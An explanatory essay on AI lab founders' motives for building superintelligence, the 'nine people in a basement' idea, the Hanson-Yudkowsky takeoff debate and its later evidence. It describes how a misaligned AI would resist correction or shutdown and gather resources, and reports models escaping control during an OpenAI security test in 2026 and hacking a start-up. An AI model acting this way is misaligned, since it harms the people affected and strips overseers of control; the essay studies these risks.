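# Why AI lab founders build superintelligence despite its dangers: motives, ideology and the "nine people in a basement" idea

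## What did the founders say could go wrong, and how can their motives be known?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A handful of companies are trying to build it. Several of their founders have said that it could end humanity, some of them before they had a company. People have long disputed why anyone with that fear would build it. Proposed explanations include fear of who else might get there first, hope for what the technology could do, money, and the wish for influence. Another is the belief, older than any of the companies, that the few people who build the first superintelligence will decide humanity's future.

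### What could go wrong

The nearer goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Time defines as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. People in the field disagree about its scope. An expert council on AGI at the World Economic Forum uses a definition limited to digital settings, while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the Forum's 2026 meeting in Davos that he would also count robotics.

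Superintelligence is the stage beyond AGI, and it may follow soon after. The fullest case for this is *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips. An AI that is good at AI research can also help to build a better successor, which then does the same faster, in a loop known as an intelligence explosion. MIRI's favorite precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and could outplay every human three days later. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and much of science doesn't. Hassabis made a similar point at Davos, saying that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because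 a machine can check its answers, whereas a new chemical compound may need a slow experiment.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. It is hard partly because developers don't write a modern AI's goals by hand. They train it by rewarding good results, which can produce a system that scores well but pursues a slightly different goal. If that system is capable enough, it has a reason to resist being corrected or switched off, since either would stop it from reaching its goal. It also has a reason to gather money, computers and other resources. Once it can plan, hack and persuade better than the people in charge of it, they may not be able to regain control.

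An AI could do all this harm without malice. Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, compared it to hand washing in a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. People who wash their hands wish the bacteria no ill, but they kill them because they are in the way. The worst outcomes, human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, are called existential risks.

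A small version of the first step has already happened. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that some of its most advanced models had escaped human control during a security test and hacked a start-up. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five AI companies, alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part and that OpenAI noticed only days later. This is very far from extinction, but it shows that a leading company can lose track of what its own systems are doing.

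### Who founded what

Five companies matter most here. All are frontier labs, which means they train the most capable models or are trying to.

| Lab | Year | Founders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (part of Google since 2014) | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and others |
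| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 2023 | Elon Musk, Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu and others |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy |

The last three have founders who had left OpenAI, so Musk and Sutskever each appear twice. This makes it harder to sort their warnings into "before" and "after".

### Warnings from before the companies

The date of a warning matters because someone with nothing to sell yet has less to gain from making it.

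Musk's early warnings are the most quoted. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes him more fully, including his remark that he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps international, so that nobody did "something very foolish". OpenAI was founded fourteen months later, but Musk had already invested in AI companies such as Vicarious, as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* noted.

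Altman's post came ten months before OpenAI's launch, and it is blunter than anything he has published since. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that surviving the arrival of such machines "may not be possible". He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that the technology would be dangerous but assume it was far off or would never come. In June of that year, with plans for OpenAI under way, he told an audience, presumably at least partly as a joke, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, and that there would be great companies in the meantime.

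Legg had been thinking about the subject for longer than either of them. *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), his doctoral thesis on the mathematics of ideal agents, ended with the wider implications of superintelligent machines. He gave his plainest warning in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. Asked in an interview about the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI, he answered maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Although he said this after the company was founded, it is hard to see what he stood to gain from it. Legg told Time that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many found the idea "completely bonkers". Such talk was more likely to damage a young company's credibility than to win it customers.

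The early evidence for Hassabis is thinner and consists largely of his own recollection. At Davos in 2026 he said that he and his colleagues had been thinking about the risks "since at least the start of DeepMind 15 years ago". That may well be true, and Legg's record makes it more plausible, but what a chief executive recalls in public is weaker evidence than a dated document.

### Warnings from after the companies

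On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed as heads of their labs. Legg and Sutskever also signed, as did Daniela Amodei, Kaplan and Olah of Anthropic, and Babuschkin and Wu of xAI. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, which helps explain how so many people could agree to it. Still, their signatures make it hard to claim that these founders didn't know about the danger.

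In May 2023 Sutskever, Altman and Brockman also wrote that superintelligence would be more powerful than any technology humanity had yet faced. That July OpenAI set up a research team under Sutskever and another scientist, and admitted that it had no solution yet for steering or controlling a superintelligent AI. Sutskever had been building AI at OpenAI for more than seven years by then, but both statements came before he founded a second company, with superintelligence in its name, the following year.

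Amodei's best-known warnings date from after he founded Anthropic. At Davos he spoke of "immense and grave risks", including systems smarter than any human slipping out of control, terrorists with biological weapons, and authoritarian states. He also said "I'm not a doomer", meaning that he rejects the view that disaster is the most likely outcome or can't be prevented. Hassabis, beside him, called the technical safety problem "very tractable" if people had the time to work on it and weren't racing each other.

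Several founders have sounded less worried as their companies have grown. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, Altman told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and that he expected the best world ever. His September 2024 essay on the coming "intelligence age" didn't mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was upheaval in the labor market. Musk's recent remarks are mixed. Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that Musk had told him the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10% to 20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). This second-hand account suggests that Musk is still worried. Yet in July he had advised people to "enjoy the ride", in an interview recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed its escaped models. Asked in September about AI ending humanity, he replied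 that we will all die one day anyway, according to Topçu (2026) in *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması*.

Founders may soften their warnings because they learn something, because investors and regulators are listening, or because they get used to the idea. The public record doesn't show which reason applies. Some of their own staff are still afraid. In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation set off calls to slow down, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, said he personally put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within ten years above 10% (澎湃新闻, 2026, *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾*).

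### Who never shared the fear

Much of the industry sees no such danger. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train these models, has repeatedly rejected talk of AI doom. In September 2026 he described safety as primarily an engineering problem, to be solved by building the technology safely rather than slowing everyone down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were closer to hysterical than valid. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reported that no leaders from Meta had signed the statement. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about AGI showing up, although his chief technology officer signed the statement. Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped.

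These people may be badly wrong, but their behavior isn't puzzling, because they think the technology is safe enough to build or sell parts for. The puzzle is about a smaller group, roughly the founders in the table above. The contrast is also evidence against the simplest cynical theory, that AI companies talk about extinction just to impress people. If such talk were so good for business, we would expect Nvidia and Meta to have joined in. There are better versions of this theory, which belong with the question of money.

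### Three kinds of evidence about motive

Nobody can observe a founder's motives directly, so every claim about them has to rest on what the founder said in public, said in private, or gave up.

Public statements are plentiful and easy to date, but they are also self-serving. A warning can make a product sound powerful and its maker sound responsible, while reassurance can calm investors and legislators. A statement is stronger evidence when it ran against the speaker's interest at the time, so Legg's 2011 interview counts for more than a signature in 2023, when the worry had become respectable. It also helps when a rival vouches for someone's sincerity. Musk said in September 2026 that the public should believe people at OpenAI and Anthropic mean it when they call their models extremely dangerous. He also called it absurd to give humanity a 10% chance of destruction and then ask investors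 how many shares they would like. But Musk competes with both companies, and a reputation for making dangerous products could hurt them.

Private records are better in one respect, because their writers usually weren't performing for the public. Many of those about OpenAI, including emails and diary entries, came out through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and the company. The case, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, also made sworn testimony public. Musk claimed that the defendants had enriched themselves by abandoning the nonprofit mission he had funded, and he asked for $134 billion, according to Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*.

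The testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, shows the value and limits of such material. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) describes her account that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him. She answered under threat of perjury, which gives her answer more weight than a remark to a journalist. But lawyers in a dispute choose which questions to ask and which pages to show a jury, and Murati now runs her own AI company. Her testimony also bears on Altman's honesty with colleagues, and only indirectly on why he wanted to build AGI. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't help much either, because the jury ruled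 on legal claims and its decision doesn't change what a diary entry reveals.

The third kind of evidence is sacrifices of money, position or time for a stated belief. By August 2015 Musk had donated $10 million for research on the risks of AI, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main organizations working on the problem, each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so the gift was five times their combined annual budgets, though a small part of his very large fortune. He then gave OpenAI about $38 million while it was a nonprofit. Greed is a poor explanation for that donation, because it bought no shares. Fear of AI would explain it, but a desire for a say in who built AI would explain it equally well. His later choices are just as ambiguous. He left OpenAI in February 2018, citing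 a conflict with Tesla, which was developing its own AI, and in 2023 he founded xAI as a for-profit competitor. He might have done that because he thought OpenAI had become reckless or because he disliked losing.

Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is similarly ambiguous. According to 澎湃新闻, he gave safety as one of the reasons, and a company does give something up by delaying a share sale. But OpenAI may also have commercial reasons to wait.

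Influence is the hardest motive to identify from all this evidence, because people can want it for two reasons. Some want it for its own sake, because they like being at the center of things and making the decisions. Others want it as a means, because they believe the outcome depends on who is in charge and they trust themselves more than the alternatives. Both groups usually act the same way. They raise billions, hire the best researchers, try to be first, and say, perhaps sincerely, that they are doing it for humanity. One person can easily have both motives and not know how much each contributes.

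The difference should show only when keeping power conflicts with the stated goal. A founder who wants influence purely as a means ought to be willing to hand the work to someone more careful, or to accept a binding rule that makes him lose the lead. Proposals are weak evidence of that willingness. Musk asked for regulation in 2014, and in 2026 he suggested that rival labs test each other's models before release, but he gave up nothing by making either proposal. Amodei made a more specific offer at Davos, though it required nothing of him until a government acted. He said he wished the technology would come more slowly, but he couldn't slow down alone because adversaries abroad were building the same thing. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out.

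## What was the "nine people in a basement" idea, and has it held up?

Amodei's suggestion that he and Hassabis could settle the pace between them assumes that very few people will decide how superintelligence arrives. That assumption is older than either man's company. In its most vivid version, a small team of programmers builds a superintelligence in a basement, and everyone else carries on as usual until it is too late to have a say.

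### Where the wording comes from

The documented phrase is "a brain in a box in a basement". Eliezer Yudkowsky used it on June 29, 2011, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that later became MIRI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes a transcript, along with their 2008 blog posts arguing about the same question. Yudkowsky said that someone else had coined the phrase and that he stole it because he loved it. He didn't say whom he stole it from, or how many people were in the basement.

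The number nine appears eleven years later, in a comment by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI will advance. Commenting on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, he looked back at the debate and wrote that "9 people taking over the world with AI" seemed even more improbable than it had at the time. He didn't mention a basement. Soon afterwards he was writing about ten people, so by nine he probably just meant "very few".

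"Nine people in a basement" therefore looks like a blend of the two. The idea is certainly Yudkowsky's, and he may have said something like the phrase in a talk or question session around 2010, but we can't attribute the wording to him without a recording or transcript.

### The argument

The idea starts with the intelligence explosion, the loop in which AI builds better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described and named it in 1965. He thought the first machine smarter than people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

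In his argument, Good didn't say who would build the machine. Yudkowsky added the claim that insight matters more than resources. He thought the human brain was a fairly simple design because its instructions have to fit into a small part of the genome, which by his count has only about 30,000 genes for the whole body. From reading the textbooks, he guessed that researchers needed about ten more deep insights into intelligence, "definitely not one" and not a thousand. He admitted this was more a feeling than a calculation. If he was right, a team needed excellent researchers and time to think. He told the audience that AI wasn't a problem for governments to solve by throwing "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at it.

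He also expected one project to pull far ahead of the others. His model was the step from chimpanzees to humans. The two species have almost the same brain areas, and only about five million years of evolution separate them, yet chimpanzees play no part in the modern economy. A small change in design had an enormous effect once it crossed some threshold. The first AI to cross a similar threshold could run experiments on its own mind and keep the parts that worked better, which its human competitors couldn't do with theirs. It could also think much faster. At a million times human speed, a year's thinking would take 31 seconds, and all the thinking time since Socrates would fit into less than a day. (Yudkowsky said eight hours, which is too low.)

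The last step concerns the AI's goals. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an outside review, summarized the Institute's reasoning. The things people value are a tiny subset of the things an AI could pursue, so an AI will probably pursue something else unless its makers take great care. If the first powerful AI can outcompete everyone, its goals will shape the future from then on, and nobody will be able to correct them.

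In this version the programmers make one decision, about what the AI should want, and then the AI rules the world instead of them. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 when Hanson seemed to treat superior power as the same thing as unfriendliness. He thought a mind could be more powerful than all its rivals without telling people what to do. Someone who wants to be a dictator and someone who wants to give humanity a benevolent machine could therefore both find reasons in this argument to be one of the people in the basement.

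### The arithmetic of an explosion

Whether AI that improves AI leads to an explosion or just to a useful boost depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose that each improvement yields k further improvements of the same size. The first gain counts as 1, the next round adds k, the one after that adds k × k, and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total approaches 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, which is ten times for k = 0.9. If k is 1.1, the rounds grow and the total has no limit.

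| k | Gain in the 50th further round | Total by then | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 117 | about 1,280 | no limit |

Nuclear engineers use the same calculation. A reactor goes critical when each splitting atom causes, on average, one more atom to split, and small changes around that point determine whether the reaction grows or dies out. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky used this comparison to restate Hanson's view. As he understood it, Hanson thought no single project would go critical like a nuclear pile, because each would do only a small part of the world's thinking about AI.

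A made-up example shows why that matters. If k is 1.1 for the whole world but each project can make only a tenth of the useful follow-up improvements by itself, each project's own k is 0.11. Its first gain then grows by only about 12% if it works alone. The world gets an explosion, but every project has to trade or copy to take part. If one project can do all the follow-up work in secret, its own k is the full 1.1.

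The sum leaves out how long a round takes, so fifty rounds could take a year or a century. It also treats k as fixed, but k may fall as researchers use up the easy improvements, or rise as the AI gets better at finding new ones. Yudkowsky knew that the theory was underdeveloped. His 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes a survey by Anders Sandberg that found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

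### The Institute's own basement

The Singularity Institute hoped to assemble such a team itself, but notes by Open Philanthropy (2011), a grant-making organization, show that it had not yet done so that February. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. He also planned to attend a conference on AGI at Google, hoping to make the connections he would need to build a "Friendly AI" team "down the line". Friendly AI was his term for an AI whose goals are good for people. Part of the plan for recruiting the team was to teach people to think more clearly and see who became interested.

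At the debate he joked that the Institute would keep its most important insights private and hope that everyone else published theirs. When someone asked whether the team in the basement would release nothing until it had the thing that would take over the world, he agreed and added that they weren't planning to have any windows in the basement. The audience laughed, but secrecy did follow from the argument, because if building superintelligence takes only ten more insights, publishing one of them could help a careless team finish first.

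The money was still only about $1 million a year in 2015, which was tiny by later standards. A small budget fits the theory, since a few brilliant people don't cost very much, even if it looks absurd for a project meant to decide the future of humanity. By October 2013 Yudkowsky was less attached to doing the work in-house. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him saying, in a conversation that included Dario Amodei, that it didn't necessarily "have to be in MIRI's basement". But he still thought that whoever did it would need far more concern about safety, from the beginning, than any existing AI project had shown.

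### Hanson's objection

Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking and that economic growth might then speed up enormously. But he doubted that one small team could get there so far ahead of everyone else.

In 2008 Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which improves the tools it uses to improve its tools, keeps them to itself, and then bursts out to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this might work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave a demonstration that introduced the world to the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was decades ahead in some ways, but it didn't take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.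 Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

By the 2011 debate, Hanson also had a historical argument. He counted three events that had sharply raised the growth rate of the human world: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost entirely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking over land and half by their neighbors copying them. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution but didn't take over the world. Each time, it was harder for the leaders to keep the gains to themselves, because others could copy or trade with them. If AI was the next such event, Hanson expected its first movers to have a modest advantage.

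The deeper disagreement was about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly content, meaning the huge stock of facts, skills and habits people have built up. He compared a mind to a city. Someone could design a better street plan than New York's and build it in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's strength comes from the people in it and the many specific things they do. An AI in a basement would be like the city in the desert because it would start out knowing almost nothing.

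Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have had millions of years to gather content of their own and still don't beat us in any branch of science. He added that an AI with the right architecture could read most of what it needed on the internet. On trade, he said that AI projects behaved more like separate species than like firms in an economy, since they wrote their own code and either published their results or kept them secret. Hanson pointed to Silicon Valley, where companies tolerate leaks of their secrets because they also learn the secrets of other companies.

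Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson kept switching between claiming that no design could be so much better than the human brain and claiming that many projects would reach such a design together. The complaint was fair. Hanson granted that a box vastly smarter than a million people would be a serious problem, and he described one way a single team might leap ahead, by learning to scan a human brain and run it on a computer. An almost-correct copy would be useless, but a correct one would work as well as a person, and if computers were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many. He thought this timing unlikely. He also said there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, and that somebody should be working on it.

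The audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson after it. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and noted that contrarians usually win such debates. Twenty fewer people chose a side the second time, so the debate seems mainly to have made people less sure.

### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been the Institute's director of research, attacked a different step in an October 2010 blog post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The scary idea was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first having a provably safe design would very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel accepted that this could happen, but complained that nobody had written down a convincing argument that it was likely. He said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds might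 well be indifferent to people, but that engineers design minds for a purpose and can teach them.

He also thought the Institute had its research plan backwards. In his view, people would learn how to make AGI safe by building early, limited systems and studying how they behaved.

The Institute's reply rests partly on its claim that human values are a very small target, which engineers can miss even if they aim roughly at it rather than choosing at random. The reply also depends on how fast AI improves. Experiments on weak systems are useful if the next system is only a little stronger, but much less useful if it jumps from harmless to superhuman in a week. So Goertzel's method works best if progress is gradual, as Hanson expects, because there is then time to make mistakes.

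The labs have worked in roughly this way. They train a model, test it, release it, and use what they learn on the next one. This has uncovered many problems that nobody would have found by thought alone. The models that escaped from OpenAI's security test in July 2026 were part of the same process, so the experiments now carry some of the risk.

### What happened instead

Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about resources. Companies put large numbers of people and computers to work on the problem, and it worked. Building the leading models now takes thousands of staff and hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is hundreds of thousands of times MIRI's 2015 budget. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the two men's predictions, likewise wrote that computing power had mattered far more than Yudkowsky's model implied.

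The change was quite recent, and some well-informed people didn't expect it. In the 2022 discussion about nine people, Christiano accepted that far fewer than ten had built GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in 2019. A LessWrong developer replied that they and "8 other smart people" could probably produce a cutting-edge system within one or two years, since training one cost only about $10 million. Ten months later OpenAI released GPT-4, and another commenter counted 290 names on its list of contributors. The developer conceded that this was counterevidence but still expected many small groups to stay less than a year behind the leaders.

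Christiano had also written that, over the next five years, he expected big models to remain the most capable, budgets and teams to keep growing, and clever ideas to add less and less compared with scale. He expected AI tools to take about a year, rather than a week, to become twice as useful. He has been right about the budgets and teams, and AI tools have not doubled in usefulness in a week.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each about half right about what makes a mind powerful. Language models gain an enormous amount of knowledge by learning to imitate text that people wrote, so Hanson was right that an AI would need to inherit what people already knew. But he expected this to happen by slowly accumulating many separate programs, or by scanning brains. Yudkowsky came closer by imagining a machine that gets most of its content from the internet.

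AI has also begun to speed up AI research, which is the central mechanism in Good's argument. In 2025, ordinary programmers got AI agents that could automate software tasks lasting hours, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to study the effect at the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

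This is a big effect, but we can't tell from a doubling alone whether an explosion has started. In the simple sum above, progress levels off at twice the first gain when k = 0.5, but it also passes through that point when k = 1.1 and keeps growing. It also matters whether only one company benefits. If several labs speed up together, Good's feedback loop is spread across an industry, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to the "nine people in a basement" idea.

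Even some skeptics now expect faster change than they used to. According to a commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Christiano told him that a slow takeoff now has only a 40% chance. Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This report is second-hand, and a fast takeoff needn't be local, but the estimate is far from a dismissal of the whole idea.

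Both men's records are hard to judge because neither made predictions precise enough to settle. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* criticized Yudkowsky for saying that he had done better than Hanson, when he had never attached dates and probabilities to his predictions. Another critique, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, drew on old white papers and mailing lists. Reading them left its author thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realized, though he acknowledged choosing the examples himself.

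### Could a small project still do it?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain might inspire future AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the basement team could still build superintelligence first. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance see large language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks these models will never reach it, and that sooner or later someone will discover a different and far more efficient kind of AI.

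His evidence that it exists is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is made of about a hundred million similar units, and he believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design is simple enough to fit in our genome. People lived on the savannah with that design, and later invented farming, computers and rockets with it unchanged. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. Once somebody does, he expects training a human-level AI from scratch to take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides.

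He expects the final stretch to be very short as well. He guesses that once the new kind of AI first does something impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of work. By comparison, he says, the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap. In calendar time, it might take two years or less. Byrnes borrows a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of progress equals the effort going in divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think the difficulty will be high but AIs doing research will supply even more effort. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low. Good's feedback loop would then be almost unnecessary, because the AI would be superhuman before it had done much work on itself.

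To the objection that someone would already have found this algorithm, given the money on offer, Byrnes replies that some simple ideas take a surprisingly long time, such as wheels on suitcases. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. That example is now awkward for him, because mathematicians now have a proof, found with AI in November 2026. He had predicted that language models would remain research aids, like search engines. His test for AGI is closer to founding a company and building it into a billion-dollar business without human help than to proving theorems, but his forecast about language models looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

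The low numbers are also the least certain part of his case. He says the estimate of computing power depends on his opinions about what the brain is computing. He relies on AlphaZero to argue that getting past human level takes little extra work, but AlphaZero is a successor to the Go program that MIRI likes to cite, so the same doubt about reasoning from board games applies. In July 2026 he added to the post that language models may have needed a long series of improvements because they rely so heavily on data and computing power, and that brain-like AI wouldn't have that problem. This is reasonable, but nobody can check it until someone builds brain-like AI.

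Even if the algorithm exists, a small team may not have it to itself for long. Language models might reach superintelligence first or discover the new algorithm themselves, and the biggest companies have the most AI researchers, both human and artificial. Byrnes doesn't think it matters much who makes the discovery, since the danger afterwards is the same, but it matters a great deal to the question of whether a handful of outsiders could decide the future.

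### Building it and deciding what it does

Byrnes and his critics mostly argue about the technical claim that a few people can build superintelligence. The small-group belief also contains a political claim, that a few people will decide what happens because of it. Either claim can be true without the other. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and hardly any of them had a say in how the United States used the bomb. Similarly, a lab can have thousands of employees and still leave its biggest decisions to a chief executive and a few board members.

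High costs may help keep the decision in few hands. Byrnes expects that once his kind of AI becomes known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train it. One tiny team might still end up deciding everything, but nobody could plan on being that team. When only a handful of companies can afford to compete, their leaders have a much better idea of who will be involved in the decision. This is why Amodei can talk about working things out with Hassabis.

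But their power has limits. They need investors, chips and electricity, and governments can interfere with all three. Staff can leave and take ideas with them, as several of the founders did at OpenAI, and people inside a company can fight over who controls it. Christiano expected the influence of individual researchers to keep growing in absolute terms while shrinking as a share of the whole. He also noted in 2022 that many labs had roughly equally good methods and none had pulled far ahead. If that continues, no single company will be able to choose for everyone.

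A group much larger than nine people could also gain a big lead. One commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* pointed out that the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States did. He argued that four years would be a very long time with AI that is improving itself. A lead of a few months might be enough if that self-improvement becomes fast. But the leading group would also need an AI that does what they intend, and no lab has shown that it can guarantee this. In Yudkowsky's version of the idea, the people who build the AI don't control what happens if alignment fails.

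The founders made their first choices before most of this evidence existed. When DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, nobody was spending billions of dollars to train a model, and leading models would not need hundreds of contributors until years later. People at the time had decent reasons to believe that a small team might determine humanity's future, and those who believed it had a strong reason to want to be on that team.

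## How did the idea reach the people who founded the labs?

In 2010 few people had heard the idea that a small team might decide humanity's future, and many of them knew each other. By June several people had asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities, what it thought of the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's reply, *Singularity Summit* (2010), gives its only sources on the subject as two blogs, Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, and conversations with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. Over the next few years this circle came into contact with people who founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

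A founder could have learned from these contacts that superintelligence might arrive within a lifetime, that it might kill everyone, or that the few people who built it first would decide what happened next. Some founders already knew part of this, so it matters which of these ideas were new to each founder.

### Legg argues with Yudkowsky

Shane Legg had the longest history with the circle, but he didn't get his interest in AGI from it. He has said he came to expect human-level AI by the late 2020s after reading the inventor Ray Kurzweil in about 2001. Legg said in *System Two Safety* (2023) that he had been thinking about AGI safety for some 20 years, which would date his concern to about 2003.

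In the autumn of 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg was arguing with Yudkowsky in the comments under one of Yudkowsky's essays. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how Yudkowsky gave up his early plans to build an AI. In late 2002 he looked back at designs he had proposed in 1997 and realized that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed him. He concluded that nobody should go ahead without knowing their AI was safe, however careless their rivals were, because even the best project in the world could end in disaster.

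Legg thought this plan was risky in practice. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that someone else would build the first powerful AGI sooner. Yudkowsky's group was small and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, so it was unlikely to finish first. If it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect humanity's future. Sotala argued similarly in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* that the Institute led in friendliness theory because almost nobody else worked on it, which was no reason to expect it to lead in building AGI.

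Yudkowsky answered that Legg wouldn't see what the problem required until he stopped thinking about his rivals and the time pressure. Another commenter said that anyone who left out friendliness was "just working for destruction", so there was no point in getting there faster. Neither reply persuaded Legg. He said most of the AI researchers he talked to thought AGI safety was nuts, even those who expected superintelligence within a few decades. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because its makers had never considered safety. He wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was likely to be the one that mattered. This was an early version of the "better us" argument, that someone will build the technology anyway, so careful people should build it first.

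The next year Legg proposed an alternative to the Institute's plan in a blog post, which *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes. He wrote that the Institute seemed to believe that only a single, centrally coordinated project working toward a provably correct design could produce anything safe. He compared this to betting on one horse, and "a highly constrained horse at that". He wanted something more like a venture capital company, which would back several promising teams, drop the ones that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible.

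That Halloween, Legg told about 50 people in London why he thought time was short. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide, which listed what he expected by the early 2020s. Researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks and a fairly good understanding of how brains learn from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and some would get promising results and gain access to the biggest supercomputers. There would still be no practical theory of how to make such an AGI friendly.

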